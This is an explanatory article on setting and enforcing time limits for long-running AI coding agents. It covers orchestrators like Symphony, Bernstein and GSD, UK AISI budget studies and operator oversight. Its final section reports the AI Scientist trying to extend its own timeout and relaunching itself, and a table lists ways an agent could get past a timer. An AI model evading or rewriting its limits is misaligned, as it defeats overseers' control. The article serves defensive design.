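| Each set-up or clean-up script | 60 seconds | A set-up failure ends the attempt; Symphony ignores a clean-up failure |
| Silence from Codex | 5 minutes | Symphony kills the agent and retries |
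| One turn | 1 hour | The attempt fails and Symphony retries |
| Turns in one session | 20 | The session ends, and Symphony checks about a second later whether the task is still open |

The five-minute limit is a stall timeout. Every 30 seconds, Symphony checks how long ago Codex last sent a message, or how long ago the run started if there has been no message yet. If more than five minutes have passed, it kills the agent. Because the checks are 30 seconds apart, the agent can be silent for up to five and a half minutes before Symphony kills it.

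These limits allow a 20-hour session of twenty one-hour turns, and if the task is still open afterwards, Symphony starts another session. After a failure it waits ten seconds before retrying, and the wait doubles each time up to five minutes. OpenAI's summary of the settings lists no total limit and no cap on retries, so a task that the agent cannot finish could keep it busy until somebody notices. This is partly deliberate, since Kotliarskyi and colleagues wanted every active task to have an agent working on it until it was done.

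A person can stop an agent by changing the status of its task in Linear, for example to "Cancelled". Symphony kills the agent at its next 30-second check. If Symphony can't reach Linear, it leaves the agents running and tries again later, so people can't stop agents this way during a Linear outage. The stall timeout and the one-hour limit would still apply.

### Why Symphony needs two timers

The two timers catch different failures, and each produces its own false alarms:

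| Situation | Five-minute stall timeout | One-hour hard limit |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process hangs in minute 2 | Stops it around minute 7 | Would stop it at minute 60 |
| The agent repeats a failing test every minute | Never stops it | Stops it at minute 60 |
| A compiler works for 12 minutes without printing anything | Probably stops it: false alarm | No effect |
| The agent makes steady progress for 70 minutes | No effect | Stops it at minute 60: false alarm |

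Steel, a company that rents browsers to AI agents, had a hard time limit on each session, five minutes by default. Ryu wrote in *Why we built inactivity timeouts* that this limit served two purposes, presumably allowing time for real work and ending crashed runs. Steel added a separate timer that closes a session when the agent stops communicating with the browser.

The silent compilation is the worse false alarm because retrying doesn't fix it. Suppose an agent under Symphony starts the 12-minute compilation straight away, and Codex sends no messages while the compiler is silent. Symphony kills the agent after about five minutes, waits ten seconds, and starts another, which runs the same compilation. With the default waits, Symphony kills eight agents this way in the first hour. It keeps the task's folder between attempts, so a later attempt might get through, but only if the compiler saves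 partial results.

A developer can raise the stall timeout above the duration of the longest silent command, but real hangs are then caught later. The developer can also count more things as activity. Ona, which provides cloud environments for software development, shuts down an environment that has been idle for a set time. It counts a running agent session as activity, but not a background build or heavy processor use. Ona therefore offers a command that keeps the environment open while a chosen process runs. This prevents a mistaken shutdown, but it also keeps the environment open if the process hangs.

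Waiting for a person can also look like a stall. If an agent asks for approval and the reviewer takes six minutes, a five-minute stall timeout may end the run before the answer arrives. OpenAI requires that approval requests never leave a run waiting indefinitely, and lets each developer decide how to ensure this. In one of OpenAI's examples, meant for trusted environments, Symphony approves every command and file change automatically, which avoids these stalls by removing the review.

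### symphony-adlc: two hard limits

A separate project, symphony-adlc, also calls its software Symphony. According to its *Agent Operations* guide, each agent has 20 minutes to run. When the time runs out, a timer attached to the agent's process sends a termination signal to the whole process tree.

The backup is a setting called `stall_timeout_ms`, which is a second hard limit on running time and, despite its name, does not measure inactivity. Every five seconds, the orchestrator checks how long each agent has been running by the clock and stops any that are over the limit. An agent that hangs in minute 2 therefore keeps its place until minute 20, whereas OpenAI's Symphony would have stopped it around minute 7.

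The backup covers cases where the main timer never goes off, such as when the program running it is blocked. The developers recommend setting the backup slightly higher than the main limit to avoid false alarms, but both default to 20 minutes. Both timers record the same result, "timed out", so the record alone won't show which one went off.

A backup timer helps most if it doesn't share the main timer's weakness. If one program runs both timers and gets blocked, neither will go off until it recovers. *Orchestrator hardening primitives* acknowledges a similar gap in Bernstein, another orchestrator for coding agents. Bernstein checks deadlines once per cycle of its main loop, so it can't check them while a task is blocking the loop. A deadline enforced by a different program, such as the one Kubernetes puts on a job, would still apply.

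symphony-adlc also caps the number of runs per task, which OpenAI's specification does not appear to do. The default is 15, and the cap survives a restart of the orchestrator. The guide suggests other values for particular kinds of project. If every run fails at its time limit, the totals including the pauses between runs would be:

| Settings | Limit per run | Runs per task | Longest total |
|---|---|---|---|
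| Small, fast projects | 10 minutes | 5 | About 53 minutes |
| Cost-sensitive use | 15 minutes | 5 | About 78 minutes |
| Default | 20 minutes | 15 | About 5 hours 50 minutes |
| Large, complex projects | 30 minutes | 15 | About 8 hours 20 minutes |

The default limit per run is only twice the limit for small projects, but the longest possible total is nearly seven times as long. Most of the difference comes from the number of runs, so a developer who wants to shorten the worst case should probably consider reducing the number of runs first.

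### Detecting agents that finish without doing anything

Neither timer catches an agent that exits after two minutes and reports success without having changed anything, so an orchestrator that simply starts the next run could repeat this all night.

symphony-adlc compares the code before and after each run. If three runs in a row end without any difference, it moves the task back to the to-do list and leaves a comment. For phases that produce a document, such as research, it compares a fingerprint of the file. The first run in such a phase gets a free pass if it produces no document. Moving the task may not stop the repetition, though, because the orchestrator also picks tasks up from the to-do list. In that case only the cap of 15 runs would.

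This is closer to measuring progress than a stall timeout is, but it only detects change, so an agent that adds one blank line per run would pass every time, while one that correctly concludes that the code needs no changes would fail. Bernstein handles correct decisions to change nothing better. If an agent reports success without saving a new version of the code, Bernstein resumes the session and prompts the agent either to save its work or to explain why there was nothing to save. It does this at most once per task, so the check can't itself become a loop. At present the check works only with agents whose sessions Bernstein can resume, such as Claude Code.

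### From a warning to a pause

A hard limit by itself interrupts an agent wherever it happens to be. GSD, short for "Get Shit Done", is a coding tool that can take a project through planning, execution and review without a person present. Its automatic mode uses graduated limits:

1. At a soft limit, GSD tells the model to wrap up.
2. An idle check looks for stalls. It is a separate timer, so a stall can presumably trigger it before the soft limit.
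3. At the hard limit, GSD pauses automatic mode.

Before giving up, GSD also prompts the model to finish output that will outlast the session, such as files, but this helps only if the model acts on the prompt.

The warning has to come early enough for the agent to act on it, and a model can't read a warning while it waits for a command to finish. If the longest test takes eight minutes and the agent needs four more to save its code and write a note, the soft limit should come at least 12 minutes before the hard one. In a 60-minute building phase, that means a warning at minute 48 or earlier. An agent warned at minute 58 could be stopped before it reads the warning.

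A pause lets someone look at what happened before the agent continues. But if GSD pauses at one in the morning, it stays paused until a person arrives.

GSD limits the time for individual pieces of work, but the total can still be very long. It divides a project into milestones of four to ten slices, each with one to seven tasks, so a milestone can have up to 70 tasks. If a developer allowed 20 minutes for each, the tasks could take more than 23 hours, before any planning or retries. GSD can also pause when spending reaches a ceiling, which would indirectly limit the total time.

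In Bernstein, a task with a deadline triggers a warning event as the deadline approaches. If the task runs past it, Bernstein fails the task and leaves a message telling the next agent that the previous attempt ran out of time, not that the code had an error. Without that message, the next agent might look for a bug that doesn't exist. Bernstein can also respond differently to a missed deadline than to other failures, for instance by retrying with a stronger model. OpenAI's Symphony likewise records "timed out" and "stalled" as different outcomes and can give the next agent different instructions on a retry.

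Bernstein applies a similar scheme to spending. It warns the operator at 80% of the budget, prepares to shut down non-essential work at 95%, and stops the run at 100%. Task deadlines are optional and spending is unlimited until someone sets a budget, although the developers present these protections as active on every run.

goflow, which runs Copilot agents through a series of steps, applies no timeout unless the developer asks for one. It follows more than 67 types of event from each session, so it would have plenty of information for a stall timeout. Instead, a person who suspects that a session is stuck has to look at the detailed output. The benefit is that goflow never kills a slow but healthy agent.

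### Passing a total down to the phases

An orchestrator that enforces a total limit has to work out, each time a phase starts, how long that phase may last. A simple rule is:

allowance = the smaller of (the phase's own limit) and (total − elapsed time − reserve)

Elapsed time is wall-clock time since the run began, including failed attempts and the pauses between them. The reserve is time set aside at the end for saving the work. The supervisor should save the work itself, since the agent may have hung.

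Take the overnight job with a total of 150 minutes and a reserve of ten. Suppose the first attempt at building fails at its 60-minute limit, and every phase uses its whole allowance:

| Phase | Own limit | Elapsed at start | Left before the reserve | Allowance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning | 15 | 0 | 140 | 15 |
| Building, first attempt | 60 | 15 | 125 | 60 |
| Building, second attempt | 60 | 75 | 65 | 60 |
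| Testing | 30 | 135 | 5 | 5 |
| Reporting | 15 | 140 | 0 | 0 |

The rule keeps the run within its total budget by cutting time from the late phases. The phases' own limits add up to 180 minutes, but only 140 are available, so testing loses 25 minutes and reporting loses all of its 15. In the morning, the company finds two hours' worth of code that is almost untested, and no report.

A better rule also sets aside a minimum for each phase still to come. If the minimums are 20 minutes for testing and five for reporting, the second attempt at building gets 150 − 75 − 10 − 25 = 40 minutes, which still leaves the last 10 minutes of the run in reserve. Building may well fail again in that time, but the company at least gets a report. If a phase's allowance still falls below its minimum, the supervisor may as well skip the phase and save the work, because running only five minutes of a 20-minute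 test suite is of little use.

Unused minutes from a phase automatically become available to later phases. If planning takes five minutes instead of 15, the second attempt at building gets 50 minutes instead of 40.

### Passing it down to other agents

The total budget has to cover any agents that the main agent starts. AWS's *AGENTSUS01-BP05 Adopt specification-driven tasks for frontier agents and long-running workflows* recommends that a parent agent pass its remaining time and budget to each child. Otherwise, the cost ceiling breaks "at the first delegation". AWS does not treat this as something the platform provides, so developers have to arrange it themselves.

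Suppose the building agent has 40 minutes, works for ten, and then starts three helpers in parallel. It needs eight minutes at the end to combine their results, so each helper can have all of the remaining 22 minutes. But the helpers have to share the remaining money. If $12 is left, giving each of them the full amount would allow them to spend $36.

Giving a helper a deadline is safer than giving it a duration. If a helper has 22 minutes but waits in a queue for ten, and its timer starts only when it begins work, it can finish ten minutes late. A fixed stop time, such as 2:40 a.m., prevents this as long as the clocks on the two machines roughly agree.

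AWS suggests, among other methods, putting the remaining budget in the child's instructions. This alone is only a soft limit, because the child may ignore the number or lose track of it. A supervisor still has to enforce the deadline from outside.

OpenAI's Symphony shows how work can fall outside a total time limit without anyone starting a helper directly. When an agent notices a possible improvement outside its task, it can file a new task in Linear. OpenAI's engineers can evaluate and schedule these tasks, and agents pick up many of them. Each new task gets a new agent with fresh limits, so a total limit per task, if a developer added one, wouldn't cover the tasks an agent files along the way.

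### Gates between phases

AWS also recommends that long workflows pause after planning, after gathering information, and after each major phase. At each pause, a person or program reviews the progress so far and decides whether to continue, change or end the run. Such a checkpoint is often called a *gate*.

Unlike a timeout, a gate checks the agent's progress when a phase ends. If the overnight agent writes a plan for the wrong feature in 12 minutes, it won't trigger a time limit, but a gate after planning could stop the run and save more than two hours. The planning phase still needs a deadline, because an agent that never finishes planning never reaches the gate.

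If a person has to approve the plan, an overnight run may have to wait until morning. To avoid this, the planning phase can run in the afternoon, so that the plan is approved and only the later phases are left for the night. When an agent does have to wait for approval, AWS advises saving its state so that it can resume without starting over. The saved state should include the time already used, or the run may get a whole new budget when it resumes, as happened in Inspect.

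Automatic gates don't have to wait for a person. GSD can run a project's tests after each task and have the agent fix any failures before moving on, though tests only catch problems that someone thought to test for. When all the slices of a milestone are done, GSD compares the results with the success criteria in the original plan.

In OpenAI's Symphony, a status such as "Human Review" can serve as a gate. Symphony does not treat this status as active by default, so the agent stops there. However, the agent usually changes the status itself, so it decides when its work is ready for review.

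AWS suggests loosening specifications that never take effect. This makes sense for gates that every run passes, since they take time and attention, but less so for a hard limit, which adds no work until it is needed and might catch only one hang a year.

OpenAI's experience is also a reason not to rely too heavily on phases. Kotliarskyi and colleagues found that treating agents as rigid steps in a fixed process "doesn't work well", because the models could do more than their assigned step. The team moved towards giving agents objectives instead. An agent that plans, builds and tests in any order has no clear boundary at which to start a phase timer or place a gate. A company that works this way has to rely more on its total limit and its stall timeout, and OpenAI's specification provides only the stall timeout.

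## UK AISI's budget tests and Claude Code's run lengths: how long a limit should be

A company that wants a total limit still has to choose how long it should be. GitHub's 20-minute default has no published measurements to support it, and researchers sometimes copy their limits from each other. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026), a study of whether agents can turn their abilities into cheap, reusable software, allows ten hours per run because earlier work did.

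To choose a time limit from data, the company needs to know how long successful runs take and how many of them it would lose by stopping sooner. The best evidence on the effect of stopping early comes from UK AISI, which varied token budgets rather than time limits.

### Budgets 10 to 50 times larger

UK AISI worked with Irregular, a security company that tests AI models. Each gave models some of its private hacking tasks with much larger budgets than usual. UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per run, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Both condensed older parts of the conversation during a run so that the model could continue after filling its context window. According to UK AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, recent models made productive use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than testers typically allow, while older models gained less.

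For about 8% of UK AISI's tasks, models succeeded only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same amount, so going from 25 to 50 million tokens helps about as much as going from one to two million, but uses 25 times as many extra tokens. The average run still cost only about $10, and the most expensive cost less than $60. The samples were large enough to show the effect but too small to measure success rates precisely.

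*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) extended the work beyond hacking. Six models from Anthropic and OpenAI attempted five *benchmarks*, which are standard sets of test tasks. Each model tried each task ten times, five with feedback on whether its answers were correct and five without. It could submit up to 999 answers per run. The researchers also reused results from two hacking tests, bringing the total to seven benchmarks and 12 models.

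| Benchmark | Usual budget, in tokens | Larger budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
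| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The gains on the first two varied a lot between models, and FrontierMath had only 12 tasks. The two software benchmarks are the most relevant to a company with a coding agent. Results on them improved little because their usual budgets were already large. However, UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the budget from one million to ten million tokens improved those results by about 25%. A small budget can therefore make a coding agent's results much worse, while doubling an already generous budget can improve them very little.

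UK AISI concludes that testing with fixed caps can systematically underestimate what models can do, especially newer ones. The tokens an agent needs rise with the time a skilled person would need, so a fixed cap cuts off the longest tasks first. No model completed one of the hacking tests, a simulated attack on a company's network that would take an expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. UK AISI recommends reporting results across a range of budgets, because a failure at a single cap may only mean the run was too short.

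McFadyen and colleagues also ended runs that had started repeating themselves. A separate model compared the answers and stopped the run when it judged three or more in a row to be equivalent. On SWE-Bench Pro, this check ended 92% of the runs without feedback, and 8% used up their tokens. On Terminal-Bench, about a third used up their tokens. A similar check might catch an agent that repeats the same failing test every minute, which a stall timeout misses.

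### From tokens to minutes

All of these are token budgets, and the number of tokens an agent uses per minute varies greatly, so "50 times larger" does not mean that an agent needs 50 times as many minutes. Terminal-Bench gives its tasks time limits of ten minutes to 3.3 hours. To compare it with the other benchmarks, McFadyen and colleagues counted how many tokens their own runs had used by the time those limits would have applied. Ten minutes came to about 930,000 tokens, or 5.6 million an hour.

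OpenAI's *Run long horizon tasks with Codex* describes an experiment in which Codex built a design tool in about 25 hours of uninterrupted work. It used about 13 million tokens, or 520,000 an hour. At that rate, 50 million tokens would last four days, compared with about nine hours at the Terminal-Bench rate. The two sources may count tokens differently, but a company clearly can't convert UK AISI's numbers into a time limit.

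The pattern probably does carry over: some hard tasks succeed only late in a run, a fixed limit affects the longest tasks most, and each extra hour tends to add less than the one before. A tester can also limit both tokens and time. *Agent in a Bottle* sets a limit of five million tokens alongside its ten-hour limit and lets the agent check how much of each remains.

Time limits from other tests are hard to find. McFadyen and colleagues checked 61 published sources for test conditions, and 47 gave no wall-clock limit.

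### How long deployed agents run

Data from real use should be a better guide to setting time limits than benchmarks, but the published figures need careful reading. Anthropic's data on Claude Code measures stretches of work, each of which ends when Claude finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The 99.9th percentile length rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes by early January 2026, while the median barely changed.

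The increase was steady across model releases. Anthropic takes this as a sign that better models were only part of the reason, and that users were also learning to trust the tool with more ambitious work. After mid-January the longest stretches became somewhat shorter. Anthropic suggests this was because the number of users doubled by mid-February and people returned from their holidays to more narrowly defined tasks.

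These figures come from interactive sessions, in which a person is usually around to reply. A company that set a 45-minute limit for overnight work because 99.9% of Claude Code's stretches are shorter would be basing it mostly on exchanges that lasted less than a minute. The figures also predate a product change. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) reported that from 14 August, new sessions on most Claude Code plans would start by default in auto mode, which reduces how often Claude stops to ask for permission.

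*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports newer data from OpenAI on the total time Codex worked for each person in a day. On 11 June 2026, the median among OpenAI employees who used it was 2.5 hours. The 99th percentile was about 71 hours, up nearly 88% since 7 April. A total that high is possible only with several agents running at once. OpenAI employees use Codex far more intensively than the company's customers do.

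A daily total doesn't show how long any single run lasted. Johnston and colleagues also left out automated batch jobs, which probably resemble overnight work more than conversations do. They removed gaps of more than 30 minutes, but a command that hung for 25 minutes would still count as agent work.

The length of a run is also different from the size of the task. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by May 2026, about a quarter of sampled individual users had made at least one request that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. Codex may have finished those requests in far less time.

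So the published figures can show how quickly habits change, but the company has to get its limit from its own runs.

### Choosing a percentile

AWS's *Timeouts, retries and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon engineers set timeouts for ordinary software. They decide what share of healthy requests they are willing to cut off by mistake, such as 0.1%, and set the timeout at the matching percentile of past response times, in this case the 99.9th.

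The method works for agents too, but a company with 200 recorded runs can't estimate a 99.9th percentile, because on average only one run in a thousand exceeds it. The 95th percentile is more realistic, since about ten of the 200 runs would exceed it. The company should use only successful runs, because the length of a hung run doesn't show how long good work takes.

A further problem is that nobody knows how long the runs that hit the old limit would have taken. With a 60-minute limit, the 95th percentile of completed runs can't exceed 60 minutes, even if the limit is far too short. To learn how long runs actually need, the company could let a sample continue well past the limit while someone watches. An agent's forecast of its own runtime can't replace this test unless someone has checked such forecasts against real runs.

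Phase limits need stricter percentiles than they seem to. Suppose the company cuts each of three phases at its 95th percentile, and the phases' lengths are independent. The share of runs that pass all three is:

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.86

About one run in seven therefore hits a limit, although each limit seems to cut off only one in twenty. To let 95% of runs through, the company would have to set each limit at about the 98.3rd percentile. However, a difficult task may be slow in every phase. The same runs would then exceed several limits, and more than 86% would pass. At most 95% can pass, because the first limit alone removes 5%.

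Adding up the three phase limits doesn't give a good total limit either. Suppose each phase normally takes 20 minutes but occasionally takes 60, again independently:

| Chance that a phase is slow | 95th percentile of each phase | Sum of the three | 95th percentile of whole runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 minutes | 180 minutes | 100 minutes |
| 4% | 20 minutes | 60 minutes | 100 minutes |

The first row shows the usual case. A run takes 180 minutes only if all three phases are slow, which happens once in a thousand runs. More than 97% of runs have at most one slow phase and finish within 100 minutes. The sum is therefore much higher than the 95th percentile of whole-run times.

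The second row is an exception. Each phase is slow too rarely to affect its own 95th percentile, but about 11.5% of runs have at least one slow phase, and a total limit of 60 minutes would stop all of those runs. Rare, long delays can cause this. The company can avoid both errors by measuring how long whole runs take, including pauses and retries, and basing the total limit on those times.

### Too tight or too loose

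A percentile shows how much good work a limit would stop, but not whether the extra time is worth paying for. Irregular has proposed measuring *cost per success*, the cost of all runs, including failures, divided by the number of successes. UK AISI expects it to fall at first as the budget grows, because more runs succeed, and then to rise as runs that will fail anyway go on for longer. Its tests with Irregular showed this pattern on difficult tasks.

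The same calculation works with time. Suppose that, without a limit, 40 of 100 runs would succeed after 20 minutes, 30 after 50 minutes, 10 after 100 minutes and 2 after 200 minutes. The other 18 would never succeed.

| Limit | Successful runs | Agent time per success | Time spent on unsuccessful runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 40 | 65 minutes | 30 hours |
| 60 minutes | 70 | 59 minutes | 30 hours |
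| 120 minutes | 80 | 71 minutes | 40 hours |
| 240 minutes | 82 | 98 minutes | 72 hours |

The 60-minute limit uses the least agent time per success, but it stops 12 runs that would have succeeded. Raising it to 120 minutes lets ten of them succeed, at 160 minutes of extra agent time each. That may well be worth it if a person would otherwise have to do the task. Raising it to 240 minutes lets only the other two succeed, at over 19 hours each, and lets 18 agents that are making no progress run unattended for another two hours each. If some of those agents are misbehaving and not just stuck, the last column matters more than the agent time used per success.

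Retries make a tight limit worse. If a task needs 100 minutes and every attempt starts from scratch, three attempts under a 60-minute limit use 180 minutes and produce nothing, while a single longer run would have finished in 100. Retrying helps when the first attempt hung by accident, but not when the task takes longer than the limit.

McFadyen and colleagues compared one long run with ten short runs that used the same total number of tokens. On Terminal-Bench, the short runs solved more tasks only once the total reached somewhere between five and ten million tokens. At ten million, the ten short runs together solved 72% of tasks and the single long run solved 66%. A task counted as solved if any of the ten runs got it right, so in real use somebody would have to recognise which run was right. Newer models tended to gain less from splitting the budget, and Anthropic's Opus 4.6 did better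 with one long run even at ten million tokens.

### When the model or its speed changes

A limit that fits one model may not fit the next. Suppose the build phase usually takes 48 minutes, 30 for the model to write its replies and 18 for the tests to run, with a 60-minute limit. Anthropic offers a faster mode for Opus 4.6 that produces text 2.5 times as quickly, which would cut the model's share to 12 minutes and the whole phase to 30. The limit would then be twice the usual time, and an agent that went wrong could do a lot more before the limit stopped it.

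If the model's server instead slowed to half its normal speed, the same work would take 78 minutes and the limit would stop it every time. Automatic retries would then add to the load on the slow server. AWS warns that in ordinary software, a small delay can turn into a complete outage once every request is retried.

A new model can make runs shorter or longer. In UK AISI's tests, newer models often needed fewer tokens for tasks they could solve, but kept making progress for longer on hard ones. The company should therefore measure run lengths again whenever it changes the model, the serving speed or the kind of task.

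That can be expensive. UK AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some tests of the most advanced models now need hundreds of millions of tokens. UK AISI has released a tool that stops repeating a test once the result is precise enough. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by between 57% and 97%, without shortening any individual run. A company could apply the same idea to measuring run lengths, as long as it kept collecting enough data to catch the rare long ones. UK AISI's tool similarly requires more data when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time.

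### How long an operator can be away

Besides the time the task needs, a limit can depend on how long the operator (the person responsible for the agent) is willing to be away.

There is a good case for starting with how long the operator is willing to leave the agent unwatched, because percentiles of past runs don't measure how much damage an agent could do. An agent that tidies documents and an agent that can edit customer records might both finish 95% of their runs within 90 minutes, yet the company might leave the first alone all night and the second for no more than half an hour. Tasks also tend to get longer as people hand over more ambitious work. If the limit always follows task length, the unwatched time grows too, without anyone deciding to increase it.

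Anthropic argues that effective oversight requires being able to intervene when it matters, not approving every action. Its data suggest that experienced users work this way. They let Claude act without approval more often than new users do, but they also interrupt it more often, in about 9% of stretches compared with 5%. Operators can't oversee an agent this way while they are asleep.

Suppose the task needs six hours and the operator is willing to be away for only two. The supervisor can pause the agent every two hours, save its state and wait for the operator to review the work. The agent still gets its six hours. UK AISI's findings about late successes are a reason not to end long runs, but the supervisor can still pause them if the agent can continue from where it stopped.

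The disadvantage, as with GSD's pauses, is that an overnight run may then wait until morning. The company could start the run earlier in the day. It could also restrict what the agent can do, for example by giving it a copy of the customer records instead of the real ones. With that restriction, the operator might reasonably be willing to stay away all night.

One objection is that tolerance is much harder to measure than run length. An operator who wants eight hours of sleep may decide that an eight-hour run is acceptable. It helps to ask a more specific question, such as how many hours of the agent's changes the company could undo by nine in the morning, and to answer it before anyone knows how long the task will take.

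Checking also takes time, and people increasingly run several agents at once. Someone with 71 hours of agent work a day, like the heaviest users at OpenAI, would have to make about 35 checks a day to look at each agent every two hours, or one check every 40 minutes, day and night. Nobody can do that carefully for long, so an operator may have to run fewer agents for a two-hour limit to be effective.

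## The AI Scientist: an experiment timeout and an agent that tried to extend it

Even a well-chosen time limit is of little use if the agent can change it. The best-known example comes from the AI Scientist, which the Tokyo company Sakana AI announced in August 2024. The system carries out machine-learning research and writes it up without human help. When some of its experiments ran out of time, it tried to extend the limit. The models behind it, such as Claude Sonnet 3.5 and GPT-4o, are now more than two years old, so the episode is weak evidence about current agents. But it is still easy to make the mistake of letting an agent change its own time limit.

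### From idea to review

The system works through five steps:

1. **Idea.** A model proposes research ideas and searches the literature to discard those that resemble published work.
2. **Experiment.** Aider, a coding assistant that runs on the same model, edits a small experiment program that people wrote as a starting point. The harness runs the program, and Aider takes notes and plans the next experiment.
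3. **Plotting.** Aider edits a second program that draws the figures.
4. **Write-up.** Aider fills in a conference template section by section and adds references.
5. **Review.** A model scores the paper using a conference's reviewing guidelines.

In *The AI Scientist*, Lu, Lu and colleagues (2024) count plotting as part of the experiment phase. They report that a batch of about fifty ideas took roughly 12 hours on eight graphics processors and cost less than $15 per paper.

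The exact limits appear in a later paper in *Nature*, which covers both this system and its successor. According to Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the original system had these caps:

| Step | Cap |
|---|---|
| Checking that an idea is new | 10 rounds of literature search |
| Experiments | 5 per idea, each with up to 4 re-attempts and a timeout of 7,200 seconds (two hours) |
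| Finding references | 20 rounds of search |
| Fixing errors in the paper's formatting | 5 rounds |

Only the experiment timeout measures time. The other caps count rounds.

If the four re-attempts are in addition to the first attempt, the experiments for one idea can run for up to 5 × 5 × 2 = 50 hours. If the first attempt is one of the four, the maximum is 40 hours. Neither figure includes the time the model spends writing code between attempts.

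Ideas normally took far less time than the 50-hour ceiling. A batch of fifty took twelve hours on eight processors, or 96 processor-hours, which is just under two hours per idea if each processor handled one idea at a time. A single idea that reached the ceiling would have occupied its processor for about four times as long as the whole batch normally took. If all fifty had reached it, the batch would have lasted about two weeks. Neither paper's main text mentions a total limit that would have prevented this.

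### What the authors reported

Lu and colleagues reported in 2024 that when experiments exceeded the time limit, The AI Scientist sometimes tried to edit the code to extend the limit instead of trying to shorten the experiment. They don't say how many times this happened or whether a longer limit ever took effect. The system could produce hundreds of papers in a week, so the behaviour may have been rare.

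The same passage describes two other incidents. In one, the system added code that made an experiment relaunch itself, and the number of running processes grew until a person intervened. In the other, it saved a copy of the model being trained after every update, which took up nearly a terabyte of storage.

After an error or a timeout, the harness sent the message back to Aider so that Aider could fix the code and try again. The model therefore received a timeout in the same way as a bug. The two obvious fixes were to make the experiment faster or to allow it more time. More time is sometimes the right answer, but a student who needed a three-hour limit would normally ask whoever runs the computers. The published descriptions don't mention any way for the AI Scientist to ask.

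### Which timer did it try to change?

The system had to edit the experiment program to do its job. A separate program, the harness, runs the experiment program and, in the code the researchers released, enforces the two-hour timeout. Sakana AI described the system as "modifying and launching its own execution script", and the "execution script" sounds like the harness.

Some readers compared the published screenshots with the released code and concluded that the timer was probably in the experiment program. Their argument has three parts:

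- The edited lines look like the timing code in the released experiment programs and nothing like the timeout in the released harness.
- The released harness doesn't give Aider its own code to edit. The screenshot therefore probably comes from an earlier version, in which the experiment program contained a timer.
- The released instructions to the model neither mention the timeout nor mark it as off limits.

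If they are right, the system changed one setting in a file it had been told to change, and broke no rule it had been given. They explain the relaunching similarly. The instructions said that a certain command would run after each edit and that the edit must use this command's format, which the model may have taken to mean that it should run the command itself.

The authors' wording partly supports the objection. Lu and colleagues (2024) placed the relaunching code "in the experiment file". *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) is a later collection of surprising AI behaviour, and two of its authors also worked on the AI Scientist. It shows both edits under a caption about the system's "own execution scripts", but the same caption puts the relaunching code in the "experiment script". The authors seem to use the two terms interchangeably, so "its own execution script" need not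 mean the harness. *AI Finds A Way* doesn't respond to the objection.

The accounts also differ on how well the researchers isolated the system. The 2024 paper describes "minimal direct sandboxing in the code", while the 2026 account refers to a controlled sandbox. Both could be true if the researchers ran everything inside a container, but neither account says so. Neither account describes the system reaching anything outside a sandbox.

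The published evidence shows that the system responded to a timeout at least once by trying to raise the limit, and that its developers had not wanted this. It doesn't show which program enforced the limit or whether the model had any reason to think the limit was fixed, and outsiders can't check because the screenshots match none of the released experiment logs. The episode is decent evidence that a model may treat a time limit as another problem to fix, but poor evidence that this model knowingly broke a rule.

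### Keeping the timer out of reach

The dispute is less important for engineers because, on either reading, the timer was in a file that the system could edit, or at least tried to edit. A time limit constrains an agent only if both the clock and the mechanism that stops the run are somewhere the agent cannot write.

If the timer was in the experiment program, a longer limit would have applied the next time the harness ran that program. If it was in the harness, the new limit might not have applied until the next launch of the harness, because a running Python program normally keeps using the code it loaded at the start. It would then have applied to every idea in the next batch. That could be worse, since whoever started that batch would have no reason to expect a different limit.

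More generally, the protection depends on where the limit is:

| Location of the limit | What it would take to get past it |
|---|---|
| In the program the agent edits | An ordinary edit |
| In a settings file that the agent's account can write to | An edit, which may take effect only at the next launch |
| In a separate process under the same account | Stopping that process |
| In a separate process under a protected account | Administrator rights on the machine |
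| On another machine | Access to that machine, or moving the work somewhere the timer can't stop it |

The first two can happen by accident, as an agent tidies up code or tries to get a test to pass. The last two are hard to defeat without doing something clearly prohibited. AgentTime, which tests whether agents keep to their allotted time, also uses a timer outside the agent.

Lu and colleagues recommend strict sandboxing, including containers, restricted internet access and limits on storage. These measures would contain much of the damage, and a storage limit would have stopped the terabyte of saved models, which a two-hour timer might not have. But a container doesn't protect a timer that runs inside it with the agent, so an agent with no internet access could still give itself another two hours.

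The relaunching incident shows why the time limit has to cover more than one process. Suppose the experiment program contains the two-hour timer and starts a copy of itself after an hour and 59 minutes. The copy's timer starts from zero, so the work can continue for almost four hours, and longer if the copy does the same. A timer outside the program keeps counting from the first launch. It must also stop the copies, which is easier if they all run in one container, because stopping the container ends every process inside it.

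An agent with administrator rights could also set the machine's clock back, so that a supervisor comparing the current time with a deadline would wait too long. A supervisor on the same machine should instead use the operating system's *monotonic clock*, which only moves forward and is unaffected by such changes.

A timer inside the experiment program can still be useful as a soft limit. It could make the program save its results after an hour and 50 minutes, while a hard limit outside the program stops the experiment at two hours. If the agent raises the soft limit, the experiment still ends at two hours, and the agent loses only the chance to save.

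Even with the outer limit, the agent can waste all its attempts if it keeps raising the inner limit and never makes the experiment faster. The harness could reduce this waste by adding to the timeout message that the limit is fixed and the next version has to run faster. It could also let the agent request an extension when two hours is too short, as long as a person or a separate program decides.

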